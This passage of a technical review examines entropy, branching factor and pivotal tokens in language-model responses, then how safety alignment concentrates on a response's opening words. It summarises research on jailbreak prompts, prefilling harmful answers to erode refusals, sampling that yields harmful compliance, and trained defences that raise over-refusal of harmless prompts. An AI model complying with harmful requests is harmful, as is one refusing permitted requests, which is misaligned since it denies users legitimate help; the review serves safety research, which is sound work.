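The texts in these studies were written by people. For text that a model generates, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over a response:

B = exp(H_total / N)

B is the branching factor, H_total is the entropy of the whole response, and N is its length in tokens. B would be 4 if the model chose among four equally likely tokens at every position, and 1 if it had no choice. Even a small branching factor leaves many possible responses. A value of 1.2 over 100 tokens is equivalent to 1.2^100, or about 83 million, equally likely responses.

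Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from base and aligned Llama models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, was typically two to five times lower in the aligned models. At the beginning of a response it could be ten times lower, at 1.2 for the aligned model and 12 for the base model. But the gap depends heavily on the task and the sampling settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the 70-billion-parameter model's branching factor was 1.31 before alignment and 1.28 after.

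Models also differ in which stage of training narrows the choice most. In one set of models, training on example responses reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and further training on preferences reduced it only to 2.17. In a 13-billion-parameter model from another family, preference training had the larger effect.

A few words may account for much of how alignment narrows a model's responses. Yang and colleagues had a large base model write responses, but let a small aligned model supply a single word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly. They conclude that alignment steers a model towards narrow paths already present in the base model. Repeating the experiment with words from a second base model would help confirm this by testing whether any confident continuation has the same effect.

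The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. The decline therefore seems to come largely from the model conditioning on its own output, and alignment makes the early decline steeper.

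In reasoning, a steady decline in entropy may be a sign of a correct solution. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, found that entropy fell towards zero over the course of correct solutions to competition problems, but stayed flat with occasional spikes in wrong ones. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each problem. On one competition, the solution with the most uneven entropy overall was correct 52% of the time, compared with 33% for the most even and 40% for an average solution. But the pattern was unreliable. With a different model and competition, the most uneven solutions were correct 18% of the time and the most even ones 27%.

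Yang and colleagues also argue that models become committed to a path. They cut off a reasoning model's responses after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings, and accuracy dropped, more sharply when the cut came at 200 tokens. The drop is hard to interpret because, if the original responses and the new endings were sampled in the same way, a response with a new ending is just another sample from the model, and average accuracy shouldn't change. Something else about the procedure must have caused the drop, so it isn't good evidence of commitment.

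The branching factor is a limited guide to pivotal tokens because it is an average and so doesn't show where the choices lie. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two-token texts have a branching factor of 2 whether there are two options at each position or four options at the first position and a fixed second token. Their main measurements also leave out unlikely tokens, because they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the distribution. Like the 5% cutoff in Forking Paths Analysis, this setting would miss a "Sure" that an aligned model writes in place of "I" only 3% of the time.

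### Even information and uneven decisions

Most of the apparent conflict between even information and a few decisive tokens comes from confusing the choice of what to say with the choice of how to word it. Uniform information density concerns how a speaker words a given message. "I can't help with that" and "I'm afraid that's something I can't help with" are both refusals, and the hypothesis predicts which one a speaker will prefer in a given context, but not whether the speaker will refuse. Branching in a model's response includes both the choice of whether to refuse and the choice of wording.

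A reply's safety can depend on a single token even when information is spread evenly across the text. Suppose a reply has four tokens, each drawn from two equally likely options. Every token has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, so both measures of unevenness are zero. But the first token alone could determine whether the reply refuses or complies, while the other three affect only its style.

Whether a response is safe also accounts for very little of the information in it. Safety is a yes-or-no outcome, so its entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At a branching factor of 1.28, a 200-token response has a total entropy of about 49 nats. Safety makes up at most 1.4% of that, so even if the total were spread evenly across the tokens, the part concerning safety could still fall on one token.

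Some of the conflict remains because entropy rate constancy covers all the information in a document, including the choice of message. Neither the falling branching factor of model responses nor the falling surprisal in news articles fits it well. The distinction between message and wording is also hard to apply to a language model because its next-token probabilities combine the two.

For the same reason, surprisal can't identify pivotal tokens. The "Sure" that lowered the safety probability by 0.747 in the earlier example has a surprisal of 2.30 nats. If the model later writes "hazardous" (probability 0.01) where it would nearly always write "dangerous", the surprisal is twice as high, at 4.61 nats, but the probability that the reply is safe doesn't change.

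Low surprisal is more informative than high surprisal because it rules out a large effect. A token with probability p can have an effect of at most 1 − p, or 1 − e^(−s) in terms of its surprisal s. An effect of 0.2 therefore requires a surprisal of at least 0.22 nats. Researchers could skip tokens that the model was almost certain to write and use their rollouts on the rest.

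## Whether uncertain tokens are the decisive ones

Skipping tokens that a model was almost certain to write saves rollouts but still leaves many positions to test. If the most uncertain positions were also the pivotal ones, measuring entropy could replace resampling altogether. The evidence that they are comes mostly from mathematics problems, and much of it concerns training rather than the effects of single tokens.

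### What entropy can rule out

If the most likely token at a position has a probability p of at least 0.5, the average squared effect at that position is at most p(1 − p). It reaches this limit only if the most likely token always leads to one outcome and every alternative always leads to the other. An entropy below 0.01 nats means that p is above 0.9987, so the limit is 0.0013. If a model solves a maths problem half the time, the total variance is 0.25, and such a position accounts for at most 0.5% of it.

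The same limit is much less useful for safety. If an aligned model gives a safe response 999 times in 1,000, the total variance is only 0.001, and a single position with an entropy below 0.01 nats could account for all of it.

High entropy guarantees nothing, because it has two parts:

H(token) = I(token; outcome) + H(token | outcome)

The first part, called mutual information, measures how much the token tells us, on average, about the way the response will end. The second part is the variation that remains among responses with the same ending, which includes most choices of wording. In the earlier example of a reply that begins with "I" or "Sure", about 0.20 of the 0.33 nats at the first word concern safety, while none of the 1.39 nats at the four synonyms do. Entropy measures only the total, so it is useful for finding pivotal tokens only if the first part tends to be large where the total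 is large.

### The 80/20 study

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write more than a million tokens of solutions to problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at 20%. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

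One experiment tested whether the uncertain positions matter more by setting one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest, then varying one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the uncertain positions improved accuracy, while raising it elsewhere could turn the text into nonsense.

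We would expect much of this even if few uncertain positions were pivotal. Lowering the temperature hardly changes a distribution that already gives one token a probability of 0.9987. Raising the temperature to 2 would cut that probability to about 0.965 if there were a single alternative, and the model would write several wrong digits or word endings in every 100 tokens. The experiment shows where a model can tolerate randomness, but we can't infer from this which positions decide its answer.

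Wang and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. The experiment compared training on all tokens with training on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch.

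| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |

Leaving out the 80% of tokens where the model was most certain did no harm, and the two larger models improved. Training the smallest model on only that 80% gave much worse results. This is strong evidence that most of the useful training signal comes from uncertain tokens, at least for these models. Llama-3.1-8B also did better when trained on only the uncertain tokens than on all tokens, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because the model scored so poorly on AIME either way.

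Low-entropy tokens give poor results partly because of how the training method works. A training step changes a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token with p near 1 contributes almost nothing, whatever its role in the solution. The models trained on high-entropy tokens also wrote longer responses, averaging 7,227 tokens instead of 5,849 for the largest model, and longer reasoning may account for some of the gain. Training on a random 20% of tokens would be a useful further comparison.

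Even without these complications, 20% is a lot of tokens. In a 7,000-token response it comes to 1,400, and the experiment can't show whether five of them decided the answer or all of them contributed a little.

### Replacing tokens where entropy is high

A more direct test is to change tokens at uncertain positions and see whether the answers change. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. On 500 maths problems with greedy decoding, the two models' top tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher at those positions than at the rest, and the trained model's top token there ranked, on average, close to second in the base model.

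They then let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats. This rule applied to between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly in one pair, came close in another, and was well above the base model's in the remaining two.

Entropy was therefore enough to locate most of the positions where using the trained model's tokens helped, without any information about where the two models disagreed. The tokens themselves still had to come from the trained model. Inserting random alternatives where the models disagreed did no better than leaving the base model alone, and often did worse.

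Akgül and colleagues also replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every point of disagreement, and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. With greedy decoding, this result is guaranteed, because correcting every disagreement produces the same text that the trained model would have written by itself. They nonetheless present it as evidence of cause and effect.

Their training results are more informative. They trained base models mainly at high-entropy positions, using 1,000 solutions that each model had written to 50 problems. Elsewhere, they kept each model's predictions close to the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two versions of the same model trained with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. The new method cost about $5, against an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the other two.

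*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, selects positions by how far the trained model's distribution differs from the base model's, instead of by entropy. The team studied two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained with tight limits on each update differed from the base model mainly where the base model was uncertain. The version trained with looser limits also differed where the base model had been confident. An entropy threshold would miss those changes, though it is unclear how much they contributed to accuracy.

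The team also swapped tokens between the models at the positions where they differed most. When the more loosely trained version supplied 7.8% of the tokens in the base model's solutions, or about 280 per response, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to 44%. With the other version, 38 tokens per response raised it from 8% to 25%. In both cases, replacing a small minority of tokens gave the base model the whole benefit of training.

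But accuracy rose gradually as more tokens were replaced. It therefore seems more likely that many tokens each contributed modestly than that one or two were pivotal, although averaging over many responses could hide a sudden jump at a different point in each.

### Wording that varies without consequence

Many uncertain positions involve only a choice of phrasing. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* estimates how many by identifying the words that organise a solution. It collects phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, groups them by meaning, and keeps the groups that appear in the most solutions. It counts every token in the remaining phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token.

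More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest varied the phrasing or calculation without changing the overall approach.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning tokens are rare. If they made up 3% of a solution, they could make up at most a tenth of the top 30% of tokens by entropy, even if every one of them had high entropy. The same is true of pivotal tokens. In a 300-token response with one pivotal token, the top 20% by entropy contains 60 tokens, and at least 59 of them are not pivotal. Entropy could still help in choosing where to run rollouts, but it could not replace them.

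A planning token isn't necessarily pivotal either. The study defines planning tokens by the phrases they belong to and doesn't measure their effect on the answer. Giving them extra weight in training can help, though. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 77.6 to 80.2. Rewarding high entropy at every token, instead of targeting planning tokens, lowered the score to 57.4.

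Other research shows that uncertain tokens are a mixed group. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides them into two groups by how widely the model draws on the earlier text to predict them. One group contains words such as "Maybe", "Wait" and "First", while the other has many pieces of formulas, such as "sqrt" and "theta". In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), the most frequent low-probability tokens include "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which can mostly be swapped for one another without affecting the reasoning.

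Studies on shortening a model's reasoning disagree about which tokens it can do without. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers removed the lowest-entropy steps, up to 80% of the total, without losing accuracy on 50 test problems. In another study, discarding high-entropy tokens improved accuracy. The review finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks points where the reasoning could take different paths or only the model's uncertainty.

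Judging by eye which words are interchangeable is also risky. In *Sparse but Critical*, the base model's replacements for words in the trained models' solutions were mostly plausible and often meant the same as the originals. Yet about 29 replacements per response cut one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to about 8%. Some of them probably had no effect, but identifying those would require rollouts.

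### Cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues provide the best comparison of entropy with measured effects. They searched seven models' responses to 230 maths problems for cliff tokens, where the estimated chance of a correct answer drops sharply. They used 64 rollouts at each position to estimate that chance. They found 709 cliffs, in only 358 of the 1,610 responses. Raising the minimum drop (before the allowance for noise) from 0.1 to 0.2 would have reduced the total to 202.

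A cliff, or sharp drop in the chance of success, often didn't settle the answer. Of the responses with at least one cliff, 47.2% had several and 32.4% still reached the correct answer. In one response, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at the first cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at the second, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Neither cliff occurred at the arithmetic error itself. Such recoveries are expected because a chance of 0.34 means that about one in three continuations still succeeds.

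Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types:

- Deterministic cliffs are the model's most likely token at a position with an entropy below 0.056 nats, which means the token had a probability above 0.99.
- Uncertain cliffs are the most likely token at a position with higher entropy.
- Sampled-off cliffs are less likely tokens at a position with higher entropy, so the model reached them through an unlucky draw.

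The table gives the share of each type. Its last column covers wrong answers to MATH500 problems and gives the success rate of new rollouts started just before and just after the first cliff.

| Model | Deterministic cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Sampled-off cliffs | Near-certain tokens as a share of all tokens | Success before → after cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 69.1% | 0.45 → 0.34 |
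| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 73.9% | 0.58 → 0.43 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% | 0.44 → 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% | 0.54 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% | 0.47 → 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 74.3% | 0.43 → 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 77.6% | 0.48 → 0.39 |

Unlucky sampling clearly contributes to cliffs. Less likely tokens at uncertain positions make up 3% to 5% of all tokens but 18% to 62% of cliffs. In Qwen3-8B, 17 cliffs occurred where the sampled token was not the model's first choice, and substituting the first choice raised the estimated chance of success in 15 of them.

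At first sight, the deterministic cliffs are strong evidence against using entropy to find decisive tokens, especially because their share grows with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama families. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, more of their failures come from errors they make with near certainty and fewer from unlucky sampling.

But tokens this likely can have almost no effect, so these cliffs are probably false alarms. Near-certain tokens are 69.1% of Qwen3-8B's tokens and 47.9% of its cliffs. If false alarms are equally likely at every token, they would make up 47.9/69.1, or about 69%, of that model's cliffs. The same calculation gives 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B.

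The new rollouts support this explanation. In the three models with the most deterministic cliffs, the success rate fell by only 0.09 to 0.15 on average, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 in the Llama models. These averages are rough because they come from 9 to 27 responses per model. The growth with model size may only mean that larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false alarms make up a larger share.

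Another finding by Ko and colleagues is consistent with this. When they gave the smallest Qwen3 model the text leading up to each of the largest model's 46 deterministic cliffs, its first choice matched the largest model's token in 44 cases. They interpret this as a shared bias, but related models would also agree on most ordinary, predictable tokens.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some low-entropy (near-certain) tokens in reasoning are overconfident errors. Writing such a token changes little, but replacing it might still correct the answer. A search for high-entropy tokens would miss such tokens.

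If the deterministic cliffs are set aside, the cliff study supports using entropy to rule out positions but not to identify pivotal ones. Depending on the model, 22% to 36% of tokens come from positions above the 0.056-nat threshold. Even a 300-token response would have at least 67 of them, while the average response had 0.44 cliffs of any type, so there were more than 100 uncertain positions for every cliff. The study counts only drops in the chance of success, and including tokens that sharply raised it would lower this ratio somewhat.

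Ko and colleagues also tested the three types as training data, using a method they call Cliff-DPO. Like the single-token training used for Phi-4, it pairs tokens that follow the same prefix, in this case a cliff token and an alternative that wasn't a cliff. They trained three small models on cliffs from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 82.2% to 84.6% after training on uncertain cliffs and to 83.1% after training on sampled-off cliffs. After training on deterministic cliffs, it was 82.1%.

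Some of this difference arose because there were far fewer deterministic pairs. With equal amounts of data, both of the other types reached 83.0%, and deterministic cliffs gave the best GSM8K score of the three for Llama-3.2-1B.

It is also unclear why the training worked. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.7% after training on deterministic cliffs, although the average probability of such tokens fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The model can't have improved by avoiding tokens it was still almost certain to write. Training on random positions instead would show how much of the gain from each type of cliff depends on finding the cliffs.

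### Confident refusals

These results are all about whether answers are correct, and safety may follow a different pattern. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy in four aligned models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They averaged the entropy over all the tokens in each response.

| Model | Safe responses (nats) | Harmful responses (nats) |
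|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 |

Shen and colleagues also sorted individual words by role. Words that acknowledge a risk had the lowest entropy, words that signal willingness to help had the highest, and general vocabulary fell in between. A search for high-entropy tokens would therefore tend to select compliance language and miss refusal language.

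This doesn't show that the decision to refuse happens at low entropy. If a model might answer the same prompt with "I" or "Sure", the entropy is the same whichever word it samples. Any difference in entropy between refusal words and compliance words must come from different prompts or from different text earlier in the response.

Much of the entropy gap between refusals and harmful responses may reflect the kinds of text involved. Refusals use stock phrases, so the words after "I cannot" are easy to predict, whereas a set of instructions can continue in many ways. Shen and colleagues suggest instead that the gap comes from a conflict between safety training and the harmful request. Comparing the harmful responses with equally detailed answers to harmless questions would test their explanation, because those answers may have high entropy too.

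### Rare branches

An unlikely token at a low-entropy position can also change the outcome. In mathematics, such tokens can be valuable. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that standard training gradually eliminated low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding entropy at every token didn't solve the problem, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost".

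They protected unlikely tokens from being suppressed too strongly, but treated the least likely ones as noise. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2% on five maths tests, 2.7 points more than with the best earlier method. This suggests that some rare tokens are worth keeping, though it doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

The same filter would be dangerous in a search for safety failures because it discards any token whose probability is at most 2% of the most likely token's. Like the 5% cutoff in Forking Paths Analysis, it would miss a "Sure" that a model writes instead of "I" only 1% of the time.

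Entropy thresholds from work on mathematical reasoning would do no better. A choice between two words has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so Akgül and colleagues' threshold of 1.2 would exclude a choice between "I" and "Sure" even if the two were equally likely. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 would include it only if both words had probabilities between about 0.40 and 0.60. A choice among four equally likely synonyms would exceed both thresholds, even though it would barely change the meaning.

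A lower threshold would catch more of these choices, but it would also include much more harmless variation. Catching a "Sure" with a probability of 0.03 would require a threshold of about 0.13 nats. In Ko and colleagues' data, between 25% and 31% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's maths solutions came from positions with at least that much entropy.

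## The opening words of a refusal

In safety research, the best evidence for pivotal tokens comes from the first few words of a response. Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and when researchers start a response with such a phrase, the rest is usually safe. Qi and colleagues, who presented this work at ICLR 2025, introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment to describe what they found.

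### Supplying the first words

The test used 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The aligned version of Meta's Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then gave the same instructions to the two base models and supplied the first words of each response. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

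| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The base models gave harmful responses about as rarely as the aligned ones when their responses began with the longest of these refusal openings. The aligned models' rates were 0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma, but they rose from near zero to over 50% when responses began in some other way.

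"I apologize" alone produces more than four-fifths of the drop in both base models. It still leaves about one response in seven harmful, presumably because a response can apologise and then comply. Qi and colleagues didn't measure safety after each token of an opening, so we can't say how much of the effect comes from "I" and how much from the words that follow. The judge also assessed harm rather than refusal, so a base model that drifted into irrelevant text after "I am unable" would count as safe. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from coherent refusals.

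### Where alignment changes the predictions

In an earlier study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found that alignment changes a model's choice of token at only a minority of positions. They had an aligned Llama-2 model answer 1,000 varied instructions by greedy decoding, then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the other tokens were words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models differed most early in a response and less as it went on.

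A token that alignment has made more likely isn't necessarily pivotal. For example, opening with "Thank you for asking" instead of going straight to the answer probably has no effect on safety. Lin and colleagues also used instructions of many kinds, so their averages are weak evidence about harmful requests in particular.

Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions. At every position in each answer, they gave the aligned and base models the text up to that point and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, when the aligned model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

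They describe this as safety training spending most of its KL "budget" on the opening. The idea of a budget comes from the fact that the divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is a sum over positions:

KL(response) = Σ E[KL at position t]

But the average E has to be taken over the aligned model's own responses, and Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers that the model would almost never write. Their curve shows that safety training left the later part of harmful answers largely unchanged, but not how the total change is distributed over the model's usual responses. Lin and colleagues used the aligned model's own responses and also found a decline, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone. Neither measured how the safety probability changes from one position to the next.

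In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of alignment that they could reproduce by changing only the final step, where a model chooses each token. This part accounted for much of alignment, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but tasks that required reasoning or understanding context depended on deeper changes.

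### Newer models

Several models newer than Llama-2 and the first Gemma show the same pattern. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested open models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. These refused nearly every harmful request when they wrote the whole response themselves, but fewer than 10% once a harmful answer was under way. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into a harmful answer, but its refusal rate also fell below 25%. These rates may slightly exaggerate the problem, because Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens.

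Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, respond to 500 harmful requests. Along these responses, they compared the model's predictions with those of a copy that had extra safety instructions in its prompt. The predictions diverged most within the first 10 tokens, and the divergence faded after about 30. It was especially large at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", but also at formatting marks such as the asterisks that begin bold text. This comparison shows where a safety instruction would change the response, which may differ from where safety training has already changed it.

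The pattern also appears in diffusion language models. *A2D* (2025) found that aligned and unaligned versions diverged less as decoding went on, regardless of the order in which the model filled in its tokens.

Refusals still often open with stock phrases. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) compiled lists of typical refusal openings for seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. Depending on the model, the lists matched 80% to 97% of refusals under greedy decoding. Most of the unmatched refusals began with a deflection, an objection or some unlisted wording, and only 4.3% began as if complying and declined later.

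But safety training can change a model's predictions well beyond the opening words. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the starting model throughout responses to safety-related prompts and low divergence on general prompts. The divergence measures how much training changed the model's predictions, and doesn't by itself show that the responses became safer.

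The evidence is therefore strongest for openly available chat models with ordinary safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested only one leading commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, which several generations of Claude have since replaced.

### Moving the decision to an explicit step

If the first few words have so much influence, a developer could use them for a deliberate decision instead of a stock phrase. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ShallowDefend* to protect Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

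Before each reply, the model writes a line assessing what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, followed by a decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE. Reinforcement learning rewards the model if its last decision in a conversation is correct and a reply follows. The researchers don't need a judge because they know in advance which conversations are harmful. A second version of the method adds a third option, SAFE-REDIRECT, and uses a classifier to score the reply instead.

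The results below are for the version without a judge. The safety figures are averages over five sets of conversations, and the over-refusal figures are for harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Model | Safe replies: original → with the new format → after training | Over-refusal: original → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% → 66.3% → 90.4% | 10.0% → 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% → 71.8% → 93.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% |

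Asking for an explicit decision helped even without training, especially for Qwen3-8B. Training made both models much safer, but they refused two to four times as many harmless requests.

To test whether the decision caused the safer replies, Ma and colleagues replaced the model's assessment and decision in 104 harmful conversations with a standard text ending in either REFUSE or COMPLY, then let the model write only the reply. The untrained models' replies were always safe after REFUSE and much less often safe after COMPLY, so the decision affected safety in both directions.

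With the decision set to COMPLY, the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones, and the Llama model trained without a judge was about as safe as when it made its own decisions. Ma and colleagues call the decision a "causal control point", which fits the untrained models well. The term seems too strong for this trained Llama model, because training had also made its reply safe when the decision was wrong. The reward depended almost entirely on the decision, but training adjusted every token the model wrote in its last turn, including the reply.

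The experiment replaced the whole assessment along with the decision, so it doesn't show that a single token caused the effect. Another comparison suggests that the decision matters more than the assessment. A Llama model trained without the decision line became less safe on all five sets of conversations, and on attacks written by people it did worse than the original model. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less.

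Ma and colleagues also report that the divergence between the trained and untrained models moved away from the first tokens, rose during the assessment and peaked near the decision. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they measured the divergence on replies that the original model had written without the new format, which contained no assessment or decision. The peak shows only that the models differed most around the position where a decision would normally come.

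### Leverage and natural variation

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote part of the response themselves. This measures how much the probability of a safe response depends on the opening (leverage), but not natural variation, which also depends on how often the model would produce each opening.

In the earlier example, replies that begin with "I" are safe 98% of the time and those that begin with "Sure" 15% of the time, so the leverage of the first word is 0.83 however often the model writes each one. Its contribution to the variance of the outcome is

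p(1 − p) × 0.83²

where p is the probability of "I". With p at 0.9, as before, the first word accounts for 67% of the total variance. If p is 0.999, it accounts for only 3%, because nearly all the harmful replies now begin with "I". The leverage is the same, but the first word has gone from deciding most outcomes to deciding very few.

An opening has the same effect on what follows whether the model wrote it or a researcher inserted it, because the model computes its next-token distribution from the prefix alone. But researchers often insert text that the model would hardly ever write, and some models react to this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they preferred independent or big-budget games, and inserted text arguing for the answer that the model normally rejects. When asked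 afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 said that between 9% and 35% of the insertions were not its own, depending on where they were, and never said this about text it had written. When the inserted text was part of its reasoning, the model abandoned the inserted position 48.6% of the time. Experiments with inserted openings may therefore underestimate how much a model's own opening affects the rest of its response.

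Measuring natural variation requires letting the model write the whole response and checking how often the outcome changes. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models, at temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, responses to the same prompt received different labels for 18% to 28% of prompts.

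These figures probably overstate how often sampling changes a model's decision. At temperature 0, where repeated responses should be identical, 5% to 12% of prompts still received more than one label, because of small computing differences and inconsistent judging. For Llama-3.1-8B, labels varied by far the most on requests for copyrighted text, and it isn't obvious that answering them is harmful. Repeated responses to a request about self-harm almost always received the same label. However, 20 responses per prompt are too few to reveal rare failures.

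Howard and colleagues took prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at several temperatures. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3.1-8B refused again 98.5% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the set of prompts. The variance in whether it refused a given prompt therefore averaged at most 0.015, compared with 0.25 for a prompt that the model refuses half the time. At a temperature of 2, the seven models tested still refused 84% to 98% of the time, and some of the other responses were garbled. But 15% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal in their ten responses at this temperature.

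Most models in this study also used settings that exclude unlikely tokens, which could keep a rare "Sure" from appearing. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability.

A model often still refuses when its opening words change. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 requests from a set of harmful prompts, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those, or roughly 21% of all samples, no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet only about 7% of the model's responses at this temperature were not refusals, so about two-thirds of the responses without a known refusal opening must still have been refusals. This suggests that the prompt has often made refusal very likely before the stock phrase appears,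 and that the model can refuse in other words.

*ShallowDefend* is a rare paper that measures both how much a model's decision to comply or refuse affects its reply and how often that decision varies between samples. Ma and colleagues sampled 12 responses to each of 104 direct harmful requests, using a range of sampling settings. The untrained Llama model rarely switched its decision to COMPLY, but when it did, about two-thirds of the replies were harmful, compared with almost none after REFUSE. After training, the models essentially never chose COMPLY. The untrained models failed much more often in the paper's longer conversations, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure how often resampling would change the decision there.

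Natural variation can be larger in models that reason before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of one model's reasoning largely determined whether it refused, while in another model the outcome emerged more gradually.

### Harm without a refusal

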